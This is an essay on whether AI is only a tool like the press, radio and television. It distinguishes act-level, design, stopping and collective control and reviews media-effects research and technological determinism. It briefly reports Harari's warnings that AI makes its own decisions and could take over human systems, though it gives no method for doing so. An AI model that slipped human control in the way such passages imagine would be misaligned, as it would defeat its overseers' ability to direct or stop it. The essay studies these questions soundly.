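# Whether AI Is Only a Tool, as the Mass Media Were, and Whether Humans Keep Control of It

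## The claim that AI is only a tool, and what would make it true

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool or an agent, and people on both sides draw conclusions from this about whether humans will stay in control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that AI is not a tool but an agent. Anoush Margaryan (2025) responded in *AI is not an agent* to a similar remark Harari made on television, arguing that AI is a tool and should remain under human control.

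People who take Margaryan's side often also compare AI with the mass media (the press, radio, film and television). In those media, a few senders reached many receivers, and people chose the content. The mass media changed politics and daily life, but editors, broadcasters and governments ran them, and on this view the same will be true of AI. The argument has also reached AI companies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised other chief executives for repeating that "AI should be just a tool" while changing nothing in their products, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

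### The two arguments

Written out in steps, the tool argument goes like this:

1. A tool has no purposes of its own.
2. AI is a tool, as the mass media were.
3. The people who use a tool control what happens with it.
4. So humans keep ultimate control of AI.

Software developers shorten the claim to "it's just a tool, it's how you use it". *AI is not “just a tool”* (Brett Codes, 2026) quotes that phrase and objects that AI is also a product, because the company that sells a model can raise its price or retire it, whatever the user wants. Pope Leo XIV put the point about users more carefully in a message published by the Vatican (2025). Quoting his predecessor Francis, he called AI "above all else a tool", and he said that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who wield them. His wording leaves room for the influence of the makers, whom he also mentions.

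*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) defends the claim that AI has no purposes of its own, only those given to it from outside. It argues that even the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from settings that developers built in, and that when a system fails to do its job, the manufacturer or operator modifies it, as with any machine. It also argues that calling such a system an agent draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy it. This is a strong defence of the first two steps, but it is hard to reconcile with the third, because it puts organisations in charge, and the person typing a question into a chatbot may have little say over what they build.

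The opposing argument has the same shape:

1. A tool leaves the decisions about its use to people.
2. AI makes decisions and produces ideas by itself, so it is an agent and not a tool.
3. People cannot count on controlling what an agent does.
4. So the comparison with the mass media fails, and human control of AI is in doubt.

Most of this argument is Harari's. In an interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that the owner of a printing press decides what to print and the owner of an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, whereas an AI starts to make such decisions itself. At Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He also relies on comparisons to get from agency to lost control.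 One, from the Gardels interview, is an autocrat who brings into the palace a subordinate far more powerful than himself. But that subordinate is frightening because of his power, since a weak subordinate would be just as much an agent.

### What the label leaves open

A car whose brakes fail on a hill is still a tool, but its driver has lost control of it, even though the car has no purposes and she knows exactly what she wants it to do. The claim that a tool is under its user's control therefore needs separate support, which for most tools comes from brake inspections, fuses, guards and long experience.

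A guide dog picks a way around obstacles, and trainers teach it to refuse a command that would take its owner into traffic. Yet the owner decides where they go, and people chose and trained the dog. Employees have far more discretion than a guide dog. Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that company owners give managers discretion because a manager told to buy materials at one fixed price couldn't save money when the market price fell. Owners accept that managers will make decisions nobody foresaw, and they hold managers to duties of loyalty and care. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, whoever acts through another counts as acting personally. That rule determines who is responsible for the act, but not whether the employer could have prevented it.

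Harari first called AI a tool and later an agent, but his warning stayed the same. At a festival in London, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). A review of his book *Nexus* in the Taipei Times (2024) quotes him calling it the first tool that can make decisions and generate ideas. Leo XIV's language also changed. Tony Lopez's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* paraphrases the pope as holding that technology is not simply a tool, though he still wants human intelligence to set the limits of its use.

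The business adviser Mark Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, considers most of Harari's forecasts speculative but takes from them the point that a system holds institutional power, "whether or not anyone calls it an agent", once an organisation connects its outputs to decisions, money and permissions. Neely would ask which decisions the system can trigger without a human signature, and who can contest them.

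### Tool, agent and autonomy

The first argument depends on defining a *tool* as something that serves purposes its user sets and has none of its own. Øyvind Bosnes Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), instead requires that a tool be predictable and that it have both a user and an object the user works on. A guitar, a midwife's ultrasound scanner and a psychologist's questionnaire meet these conditions, but he argues that AI does not. Predictability seems too strict a requirement, since dice are unpredictable by design but still serve their users' purposes.

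The word *agent* is more confusing because engineers and philosophers use it differently. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of software agents, compares the technical use, for programs that carry out tasks, with the philosophical use, which is tied to intentions and other mental states.

An *agent in the thin sense* is a system that selects actions toward a goal and would select different ones if their effects changed. A route planner fits this definition, because it sends the driver another way when a bridge on its map is closed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), is looser and covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some definitions include even thermostats, but it reserves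 the word for systems that deliberate with a model of the world. For legal purposes, behaviour may be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about liability for AI agents, looks for systems that behave like competent, goal-seeking agents and respond to incentives.

An *agent in the thick sense* is a being that acts on its own intentions and reasons and can bear moral responsibility. Margaryan uses this sense when she says that machines lack forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. Computer science has a related "stronger notion of agency", which includes knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this notion to work of the 1990s. By such a standard, everyday talk of software agents is often metaphor, as *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes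 it.

There is also a middle position. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports proposals to treat agency as a matter of degree. It also reports the view of the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders that an artificial agent needs interactivity, autonomy and the ability to learn, none of which requires a mind.

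Much of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan comes from using "agency" in these two different senses. He points to decisions and new ideas, which are evidence of agency in the thin sense, while she denies agency in the thick sense, so they could both be right about the same machine. The opposing argument assumes that a tool can't be an agent, but the route planner is both. It is an agent in the thin sense, and it is a tool because the driver chooses the destination. Even if AI has no intentions, humans may not keep control of it, since a chess program has no intentions in Margaryan's sense and still beats the person who wrote it.

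*Operational autonomy* means running without step-by-step human direction, and a system can have it without choosing its own ends. Fagan defines an "autonomous tool" as a device of human origin that performs a useful task without oversight. His main example is an email newsletter run by a program that collects articles from the web, sorts them by topic, sends them to subscribers and takes the payments. The program could also adjust the selection to what readers open most, and it would go on publishing if every record of its owner vanished. It has a great deal of operational autonomy, but all of its work serves an end that a person gave it.

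### Four meanings of "ultimate control"

Both arguments end in a statement about control, and "ultimate control" can mean at least four things.

*Act-level control* is the power to direct or veto a single action. Someone who reads a drafted email before sending it has this control. It can weaken even when a person formally keeps it. Harari told *The Economist* that in war humans still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*.

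*Design control* belongs to the people who set a system's objective, training and limits. The maker of an electric kettle has design control because its engineers fitted a cut-out that switches the kettle off when the water boils, even if nobody is in the kitchen.

*Stopping control* is the ability to halt a system in time to prevent harm. An escalator's red stop button provides this control if someone is near enough to press it, but a recall letter that arrives after the crash does not.

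*Collective control* is a society's ability to decide whether and how it will use a technology. A town exercises it by voting to close its centre to cars, even if it has no power over any particular car. Amodei's statement of November 2026 was mostly about collective control. Amanda Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reads it as distinguishing whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more work on their own. He rejected machine government and wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A society could keep AI subject to those processes and still give up act-level control over millions of routine decisions.

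People can easily have control at one level and lack it at another. Suppose a bank lets a program approve and refuse small loans. No clerk sees individual refusals, so the bank has no act-level control. Its staff have design control, because they chose the criteria and can change them. They can also switch the program off tomorrow, but today's refusals have already gone out. Parliament can forbid the practice altogether. Humans therefore control the program through its design and the law, but an applicant who lost a flat because of a wrong refusal has reason to care that no one reviewed the decision and that switching the program off would come too late to stop it.

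The strong form of the tool argument holds only if the system pursues no goal except the one its user sets, and the user can veto its actions or stop it in time. Both conditions are factual, and products can differ in whether they meet them. In the weaker form, humans keep control only in the sense that some people could redesign or ban the system. That may well be true of AI in general, but it doesn't give a particular user control, and it could be equally true of a system that is an agent rather than a tool.

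### Who does what, from the printing press to the AI agent

Three kinds of program come up repeatedly in the dispute. The first is the *ranking algorithm*, which determines which posts or videos each user of a service sees, and in what order. It typically gives each candidate a score, often an estimate of how likely the user is to watch or respond, and puts the highest scores first. The user's reaction then feeds into later estimates. Fagan notes that no Netflix employee adjusts the recommendations to a customer's habits. A passage of *Nexus*, quoted on the blog Monday Morning Memo, compares such programs to newspaper editors rather than to printing presses or radio sets.

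A *language model* is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A chatbot is a language model with a conversation window, and it generates new sentences rather than retrieving stored ones.

An *AI agent* is a product in which a language model plans and takes actions through software with little supervision. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. Fagan compares ChatGPT with AutoGPT, an early AI agent, using the example of a birthday party. When asked for help, ChatGPT lists things to consider, while AutoGPT works out the theme and guest list and shops for gifts. Meredith Whittaker,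 president of the messaging service Signal, uses the same example in Open to Debate's *Transcript* of a debate on such products. She lists what the program needs: the user's contacts, credit card and perhaps calendar, and the power to control the browser and in effect impersonate the user.

The table compares these products with two of the older media. Composing means producing the words or images, and selecting means choosing what reaches the audience. Addressing the individual means fitting the message to one person, and acting means doing something beyond producing or delivering a message, such as paying a bill.

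| | Who composes | Who selects | Who addresses the individual | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Authors | Editors and publishers | Nobody; every copy is the same | Readers |
| Radio station | Writers, presenters, musicians | Station staff | Nobody; everyone hears the same programme | Listeners |
| Ranked feed | Mostly users, news outlets and advertisers | The ranking algorithm, toward a target the company sets | The ranking algorithm, through its choice of posts | Users |
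| Chatbot | The language model, at the user's request | The language model, within limits the developer sets | The language model | The user |
| AI agent | The language model | The language model, within the user's request and the developer's limits | The language model, which may also write to third parties | The AI agent, with permissions that people grant |

In the first two rows of the table, people do every task, and in each later row a program takes over at least one more. The comparison with the mass media is therefore closest for the feed, where people still write most of what appears, and it mostly fails for the AI agent. Harari remarks that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it. That difference between the press and AI concerns only composition, so it already holds for a chatbot.

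The table records who performs a task, not who controls it. A ranked feed selects posts for a company's purposes, so it may be the company's tool rather than a tool of the person scrolling. The user of an AI agent may even be another AI agent, since *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever issues the initial request. The last column also depends more on permissions than on the model. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* contrasts an AI agent allowed to suggest a reply to a customer with one allowed to send it. The same program could do either, but an employee can veto the reply only in the first case.

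## Press, radio and television as tools, 1920s to 1980s

Regular radio broadcasting began in the 1920s, and by the end of the 1950s most American homes had a television set. Governments had recently used posters, leaflets and planted news stories to fight a world war, and many observers of both media feared that whoever controlled a transmitter would also control its audience. Broadcasters answered that a transmitter is neither good nor bad and that only the people who use it deserve praise or blame. This view, the *neutrality thesis*, matters to the tool argument because, if it is right, anyone worried about a medium can focus on the people who run it rather than on the machine.

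### Sarnoff, McLuhan and the neutrality thesis

David Sarnoff ran the Radio Corporation of America, which sold radio and television sets and owned NBC. When he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Notre Dame, he complained that people blame instruments for wrongs that their users commit. "The products of modern science are not in themselves good or bad," he said, arguing that their value depends on how people use them. He made the same argument about print, which had circulated a lot of trash but also spread the Bible and the thoughts of philosophers.

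People remember the speech mostly because the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan attacked it in *Understanding Media* (1964). He called it "the voice of the current somnambulism" and tested its reasoning by substituting other nouns in Sarnoff's sentence. Apple pie and the smallpox virus would then be neither good nor bad in themselves, and firearms would be good if the bullets reached the right people. The smallpox example is a bit unfair, since Sarnoff was talking about products with many ordinary uses and the virus has hardly any.

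McLuhan's better argument is about scale. He wrote that the railway sped up and enlarged existing movement, and so produced new kinds of cities, work and leisure. This happened in tropical and northern countries alike, whatever the trains carried. Factory machinery reorganised people's working lives whether it made cornflakes or Cadillacs. He thought content distracts people from such changes. They notice electric light as a medium only when it spells out a brand name, he argued, although it also makes night baseball possible.

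Sarnoff could accept all of this and keep his thesis. McLuhan was describing the size and kind of a technology's effects, while Sarnoff was talking about its moral value, so a railway may transform a city and still be neither good nor bad. But McLuhan's argument weakens the inference from "its value depends on its use" to "its users control the results". Passengers choose their destinations and merchants choose their cargo, but none of them decides what sort of city will grow up around the station.

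The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis a much fuller defence in 2014, in a chapter titled "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, states the strong version in one line: necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but he locates the values in the builders and never in the thing they build. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

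1. If artefacts embodied values in more than a trivial sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values by examining artefacts.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt asks his reader to point to the value in a drawing of a road bridge. If the reader points to the arrow that marks the clearance, Pitt answers that this is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and asks why only one of them should count as a human value. The finished bridge contains bricks and stones, he argues, but no value that can be seen or weighed. He also asks whose values a thing would hold, since a university's president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

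Because the thesis includes the word "necessarily", a critic can refute it with one possible artefact that embodies a moral value, even if many others are neutral, as Heyndels points out. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give the example of a sea dike. Its function is to protect against flooding, which is hard to separate from the value of safety, whereas a knife's function is to cut, which is separate from the good or bad ends that cutting serves. Miller discusses city benches with high bars that divide them into single seats so that homeless people cannot lie down. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if a value-laden function requires certain physical features and there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

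Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, when he describes the bridge. A list of materials and distances contains no values, but it also leaves out what makes the object a bridge, which is that people made it to do something. A proper description of an artefact includes its functions and the intentions behind it, and Heyndels draws on biology and the social sciences to argue that researchers can identify functions empirically. This seems the more convincing reply, since a bus driver can see what a low bridge prevents without finding a value in its materials.

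Other critics look at what a technology does to the person holding it. Miller cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's example of a gun, which turns its holder into a potential gunman and the opponent into a potential victim. Miller doubts that this holds for everyone. He carried a rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. But the writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would sooner or later fire it. Andrew Feenberg's *On Guns and other Devices* looks at whole societies instead of individuals, and argues that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

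In a 2017 essay for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, John Danaher wrote that the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the ill effects of what they create. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call Pitt's defence of neutrality the best but reject it, and recommend that designers consider moral values while building.

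Radio is an example of a design that favours some people over others, whatever is broadcast. The playwright Bertolt Brecht complained in 1932 that radio only distributed, and he wanted listeners to be able to speak as well as hear. An ordinary receiver cannot transmit, so its owner can only choose a station or switch it off. Dikes, benches and receivers all count against Pitt's thesis, but people controlled the design of each, so a defender of the tool argument can give up neutrality and still hold that humans are in charge.

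### How far the media moved their audiences

Researchers could test the fear that broadcasters controlled their listeners, because it was a claim about facts. The political scientist Harold Lasswell began by studying First World War propaganda, which he described in a 1927 book. He defined propaganda as the management of collective attitudes through the manipulation of significant symbols, and he thought that, as a tool, it was no more moral or immoral than a pump handle. Lasswell could document what propagandists on each side had printed and why, but he had no survey of their readers, so his work is much better evidence of how they tried to persuade people than of whether they succeeded.

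Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet tried to measure success in *The People's Choice*, their study of the 1940 presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They used a panel, in which interviewers return to the same people again and again, a method that Jeřábek (2000) examines in detail in *Panelové šetření*. Two separate polls can show that a candidate gained three points, but unlike a panel, they cannot show which voters moved or whether large movements in both directions cancelled out.

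The study took place in Erie County, Ohio, between Cleveland and Toledo. According to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s*, 15 local interviewers, most of them women, followed 2,400 carefully chosen voters from May to October. The researchers divided the voters into four groups of 600. One group, the main panel, answered questions every month, and the other three served as controls to check whether repeated interviews changed people's answers. Herrero (2025), in *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow*, used archives to recover the contributions of the women on the research team, whom histories of the field had left out.

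The campaign converted few people. About 8 per cent of the panel switched from one party to the other, while just over half kept their original preference. Many of those who decided late mentioned other people as an influence. From this the researchers derived the *two-step flow*, the hypothesis that ideas often travel from radio and print to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to less active people. Elihu Katz reviewed the later tests in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged that they had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it. In *His Master's Voice* (2022), Katz recalled that the original evidence was thin, because it consisted of people's own reports that they generally influenced others or that others influenced them.

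Joseph Klapper, who later directed social research at the broadcaster CBS, summarised the period's findings in a 1960 book. According to Papacharissi in *Uses and Gratifications*, he concluded that the media seem to have less power than the average citizen supposes, that their effects are minor, and that the process of influence depends on many psychological and social factors. Scholars came to call this the *limited effects* view. Klapper (1963) repeated that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" and tends to reinforce what people already believe. He also complained that the public kept asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the media debase taste, and that researchers had harmed their field by accepting them.

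The evidence for limited effects is not enough to dismiss the fear of media control. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, report criticism that the Erie County findings depended on their time and place. The study followed one campaign in one county, in a year when hardly anyone owned a television. Todd Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, also accused the researchers of working with a faulty idea of importance, which in effect justified the existing system of media ownership. His criticism has considerable merit. A party whose broadcasts stop its own supporters from drifting away has gained something valuable, even if the broadcasts convert no one. Asking people how they voted also cannot show whether the media influenced what the election was about.

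Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied that influence during the 1968 campaign. They started from the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* describes interviews with 100 voters who had not firmly decided how to vote, drawn at random from the electoral lists of five precincts in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Each voter listed what they saw as the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that served the town, and separated major items from minor ones. A television story counted as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was among the first three of the evening.

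The voters' ranking of issues matched the media's almost perfectly. The correlation was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 means complete agreement. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just picking up the news about their preferred candidate. Of their 100 respondents, 45 leaned towards Hubert Humphrey, Richard Nixon or George Wallace. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these people's priorities agreed better with all the political news than with news about their own candidate or party, which is hard to explain if they were listening only to their own side.

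McCombs and Shaw admitted that correlations do not prove the media set the agenda. Their breakdown of the coverage lists five main issues, and a correlation over so few items can easily be very high. Editors might also have followed their readers' interests, though the researchers thought this unlikely because five of the nine media were national and the other four were based outside Chapel Hill. A harder problem is that a riot or a battle may put the same issue on front pages and in voters' minds. Later studies covered longer periods and found the same pattern. McCombs reports that most comparisons give correlations of +.50 or better, and that news magazine coverage across the 1960s correlated at +.78 with what Gallup's respondents named as the country's most important problem.

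Experiments can separate the effects of news coverage from the effects of the events it reports. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder secretly edited a week of television news and showed it to residents of New Haven, Connecticut. Viewers who saw added stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem than did viewers who saw none of these stories. Both groups watched during the same week, so events could not explain the difference.

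Economists have since measured the effect on votes as well. American cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News at different times after its launch in October 1996, so Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, could compare towns that had the channel by the 2000 election with otherwise similar towns that did not. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. They estimated that the channel had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers who were not already Republican voters, depending mainly on how one counts the audience. Even an effect that Klapper might have called minor can matter in a close election, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

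Maja Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared German districts with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government broadcast its own political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, and by the election that March radio was helping the Nazis. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak.

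The German result partly supports Klapper, since listeners' predispositions mattered as much as he had said, but it does not support the conclusion that media effects are small. Researchers would also ask how large the effects of hate radio were in Rwanda. Sarnoff would have found some support in the German case too, because the same transmitters worked against the Nazis and then for them once different people gave the orders. But the power to turn the medium to the opposite use belonged to the government. German listeners could turn off their radios throughout, but this did very little to protect the Jews whom their neighbours denounced.

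### Who controlled a broadcast, and who answered for it

Janowitz, Schramm and colleagues, in *Communication, Mass*, define mass communications as the institutions and techniques by which "specialized social groups employ technological devices" to spread symbols to an audience. This definition treats the devices as tools that people use. A newspaper's owner appoints an editor, and the editor decides which reports to print. McCombs and Shaw mention that a typical newspaper of the 1960s used only about 15 per cent of the material that reached it on a given day. But editors did not choose freely. Many of their stories came from the same few wire services, and they shared professional ideas about what counts as major news, which is one reason the nine media in the Chapel Hill study covered the campaign so similarly.

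Broadcasters had act-level control over most of what they sent. A writer produced a script, a producer approved it, and an announcer read it. Live programmes were riskier, and stations that put callers on the air began to delay the sound by a few seconds so a producer could cut an obscenity before anyone heard it. The delay gave them stopping control only over dangers a producer could recognise within seconds, so a false report in a calm voice was still broadcast.

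Governments controlled broadcasting through licences. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so in 1927 the United States set up a commission to allot frequencies. Stations had to apply to renew their licences to stay on the air. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, used his station to prescribe his own medicines to listeners who wrote in with their symptoms. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930, and a federal court upheld the refusal the following year. Brinkley then moved to a more powerful station just across the Mexican border and went on broadcasting to the same audience.

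Licences could also carry conditions about content. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?* (Caplan and boyd, 2016) describes the doctrine and the British regulator Ofcom's due impartiality requirement as rules meant to stop those who run a medium from favouring one party. Newspapers needed no licence in either country, but anyone defamed by a newspaper or broadcaster could sue for libel.

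A libel suit shows what it meant for a person to be responsible for a broadcast. In 1973 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* cast doubt on Anthony Herbert, an army officer who had accused his superiors of covering up war crimes in Vietnam. Herbert sued CBS, Barry Lando, who had produced the report, and Mike Wallace, who had presented it. Under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public officials could win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, and the courts had since extended the rule to public figures like Herbert. His lawyers therefore needed to find out what Lando had believed while making the programme.

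Lando was questioned on and off for more than a year, and the transcript filled nearly 3,000 pages. He described whom he had interviewed and what they had told him, but he declined to explain why he had trusted some of them over others, arguing that freedom of the press protected such editorial judgments. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that he had to answer. Herbert still lost when an appeals court dismissed the rest of his case in 1986. Lando was answerable even though he was not liable, because he had chosen one witness over another and could explain why, and a court could compel him to do so.

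A small number of people held most of this control, and the audience had little. Before Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, educational broadcasters asked it to set aside part of the spectrum for public-interest programming, but the commercial radio industry defeated the proposal. Caplan and boyd argue that traditional media became more consolidated and hierarchical over the twentieth century and offered a very limited set of issues and perspectives, which often reflected the values of the people with the power to define them. Humans certainly controlled American radio, but that did little for listeners who disliked every station they could receive.

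### Ellul, Winner and control lost without a rival will

When Harari compares AI with an overmighty subordinate, he imagines people losing control to something else that makes decisions. An older tradition of criticism holds that people can lose control of a technology that makes no decisions. Its best-known author, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, wrote about *technique*, by which he meant all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that aim at absolute efficiency. These include assembly lines, advertising and office procedure. In passages from *The Technological Society* quoted by Chandler (1995) in *Technological or Media Determinism*, Ellul declares that technique "has become autonomous", obeys its own laws, and reduces the human being to "a slug inserted into a slot machine".

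Ellul's reasoning does not require machines to have wishes, although it can sound as if he thought they did. Suppose that one manufacturer adopts a faster method. Its competitors must follow or lose their customers, and armies and political parties face the same pressure. Nobody forbids them to refuse, and nobody decides that the whole industry should adopt the method, yet it spreads as though they had no choice.

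Chandler is sceptical of these theories, known as *technological determinism*, which treat technology as the main cause of social change. He objects that they lump a huge variety of devices and methods together as "Technology" and then credit it with a will of its own. He observes that a clock can run for long periods without anyone's intervention but does not select its own goal, so its autonomy is only operational. He also notes the critics' reply that society shapes technology and can control it. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, thinks the two camps are often arguing about different objects. Defenders of the instrument view usually have in mind an artefact such as a hammer, which a user picks up and puts down, while determinists are usually thinking of a large system with people among its components, where it is much less clear who is guiding the operation.

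Swer adds that many determinists accept that technology is neutral in value. The neutrality thesis therefore does not settle whether people are in control. Someone could agree with all of Sarnoff's speech and still believe that no one controls the television industry.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner worked out how this might happen. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means. Normally people start with a purpose and look for a tool. But a large technical organisation has staff, equipment and debts, so it cannot wait for someone to need it. It may lobby the officials who regulate it, advertise to create demand for its existing products, or look for a new mission once it has completed the old one. Television could lead to similar changes in politics. A party that first buys airtime to explain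 its policies may end up cutting them down to whatever fits into thirty seconds. Each adviser who cuts a sentence does so deliberately and for a good reason, but the party still ends up with a purpose that nobody in it set out to adopt.

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner called the attitude that lets this happen *technological somnambulism*. The word recalls McLuhan's insult to Sarnoff, and the diagnosis is similar. People think of technologies as things they pick up, use and put down, so they ask only whether a device works and whether someone might misuse it, and not how ordinary, proper use will change their days, jobs and dealings with neighbours. They find out when the change is already hard to undo.

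Winner's most famous example comes from his 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* The planner Robert Moses built parkways on Long Island with bridges too low for buses, some with only about nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner argued that Moses did this deliberately, and that it kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches he had developed. If Winner was right, the bridges gave effect to Moses's prejudice for decades without guards or a law that anyone could challenge.

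Winner's account of Moses's bridges is in doubt. Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the rules already barred buses and commercial vehicles from the parkways, whatever the height of the bridges, and that other roads led to the beaches. In the same year Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper treated the story as something like an urban legend. Heyndels is right that a merely possible bridge would refute Pitt's claim that artefacts can never embody values. But showing that technologies actually constrain people requires a real example. Even if Winner's account is accurate in every detail, it is a poor example of technology out of control, because Moses would have been in complete control and the bridges would have been his tools.

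The same essay contains a better but less quoted case. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine for harvesting tomatoes. It handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty varieties to suit it, an almost literal example of reverse adaptation. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers wanted to cut the cost of harvesting, and they succeeded. Winner did not think anyone had plotted to ruin small farmers.

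Historians and sociologists replied that social groups had shaped these technologies all along. The usual example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in 1984. Young men liked the high-wheeled machine of the 1870s because it was fast and dangerous. Women and older riders avoided it because it was dangerous, and manufacturers who wanted to sell to them experimented with lower designs. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders began winning races on it. Different groups wanted different bicycles, and the outcome depended on which groups the makers listened to, so technology alone did not determine each step.

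Broadcasting supports this reply rather well. Britain and the United States had much the same transmitters in the 1920s but developed quite different kinds of radio. Britain gave radio to a public corporation, the BBC, and funded it with a fee on receivers, while American stations sold advertising. Salsone, Stein and colleagues, in *Technological Determinism*, a textbook chapter by students, quote the historian Lynn White making the same point: "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter." They also quote a more guarded remark by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, that technology shapes "the structure of the battle but not every outcome".

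Pool's version fits the evidence better than White's. A presidential candidate in 1960 could stay off television, just as a manufacturer could keep its old machinery, but only at the risk of losing to competitors who adopted the new technology. People also lose the freedom to shape a technology as it becomes established. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. American educational broadcasters lost their fight against commercial radio in 1934, when it was little more than a decade old. Congress did not create a national corporation to fund public broadcasting until 1967, and by then the commercial networks had held the main audience for a generation.

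### What each side can take from broadcasting

This history gives a good deal of support to the view that AI is only a tool. Radio and television frightened people but never acquired purposes of their own. Editors and producers chose what to publish or broadcast, and a court could call them to explain their choices. Governments granted licences and sometimes took them away. German radio switched from opposing the Nazis to supporting them because people in power ordered it to.

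The other side can accept all of these facts. Even with editors, licensing commissions and libel courts, the evening news influenced which problems voters worried about, and politics was changing to suit the camera. Editors kept control over individual acts, since they still approved each story, but collective control over television's effects on society as a whole was weak. Swer argues that even the gloomiest critics wrote to inform and empower their readers, which would make little sense if they had thought the situation hopeless.

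The two lessons do not apply equally well to a new technology. The reassuring one depends on people such as Lando, who read the material, chose among it and could explain the choice. It applies to another medium only to the extent that somebody there does the same job. Reverse adaptation took hold while all of those people were doing this job, so there is no obvious reason to expect less of it in a medium that has fewer of them.

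## Machines that learn, and when a machine counts as an agent, from 1960

Barry Lando could tell a court why he had trusted one witness over another because he had made the choice himself. Whether anyone can explain a computer's choices in the same way depends on how much of its behaviour comes from its programmers. Ada Lovelace answered this question in 1843, in notes she added to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to overrate the machine, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do only what people know how to order it to do.

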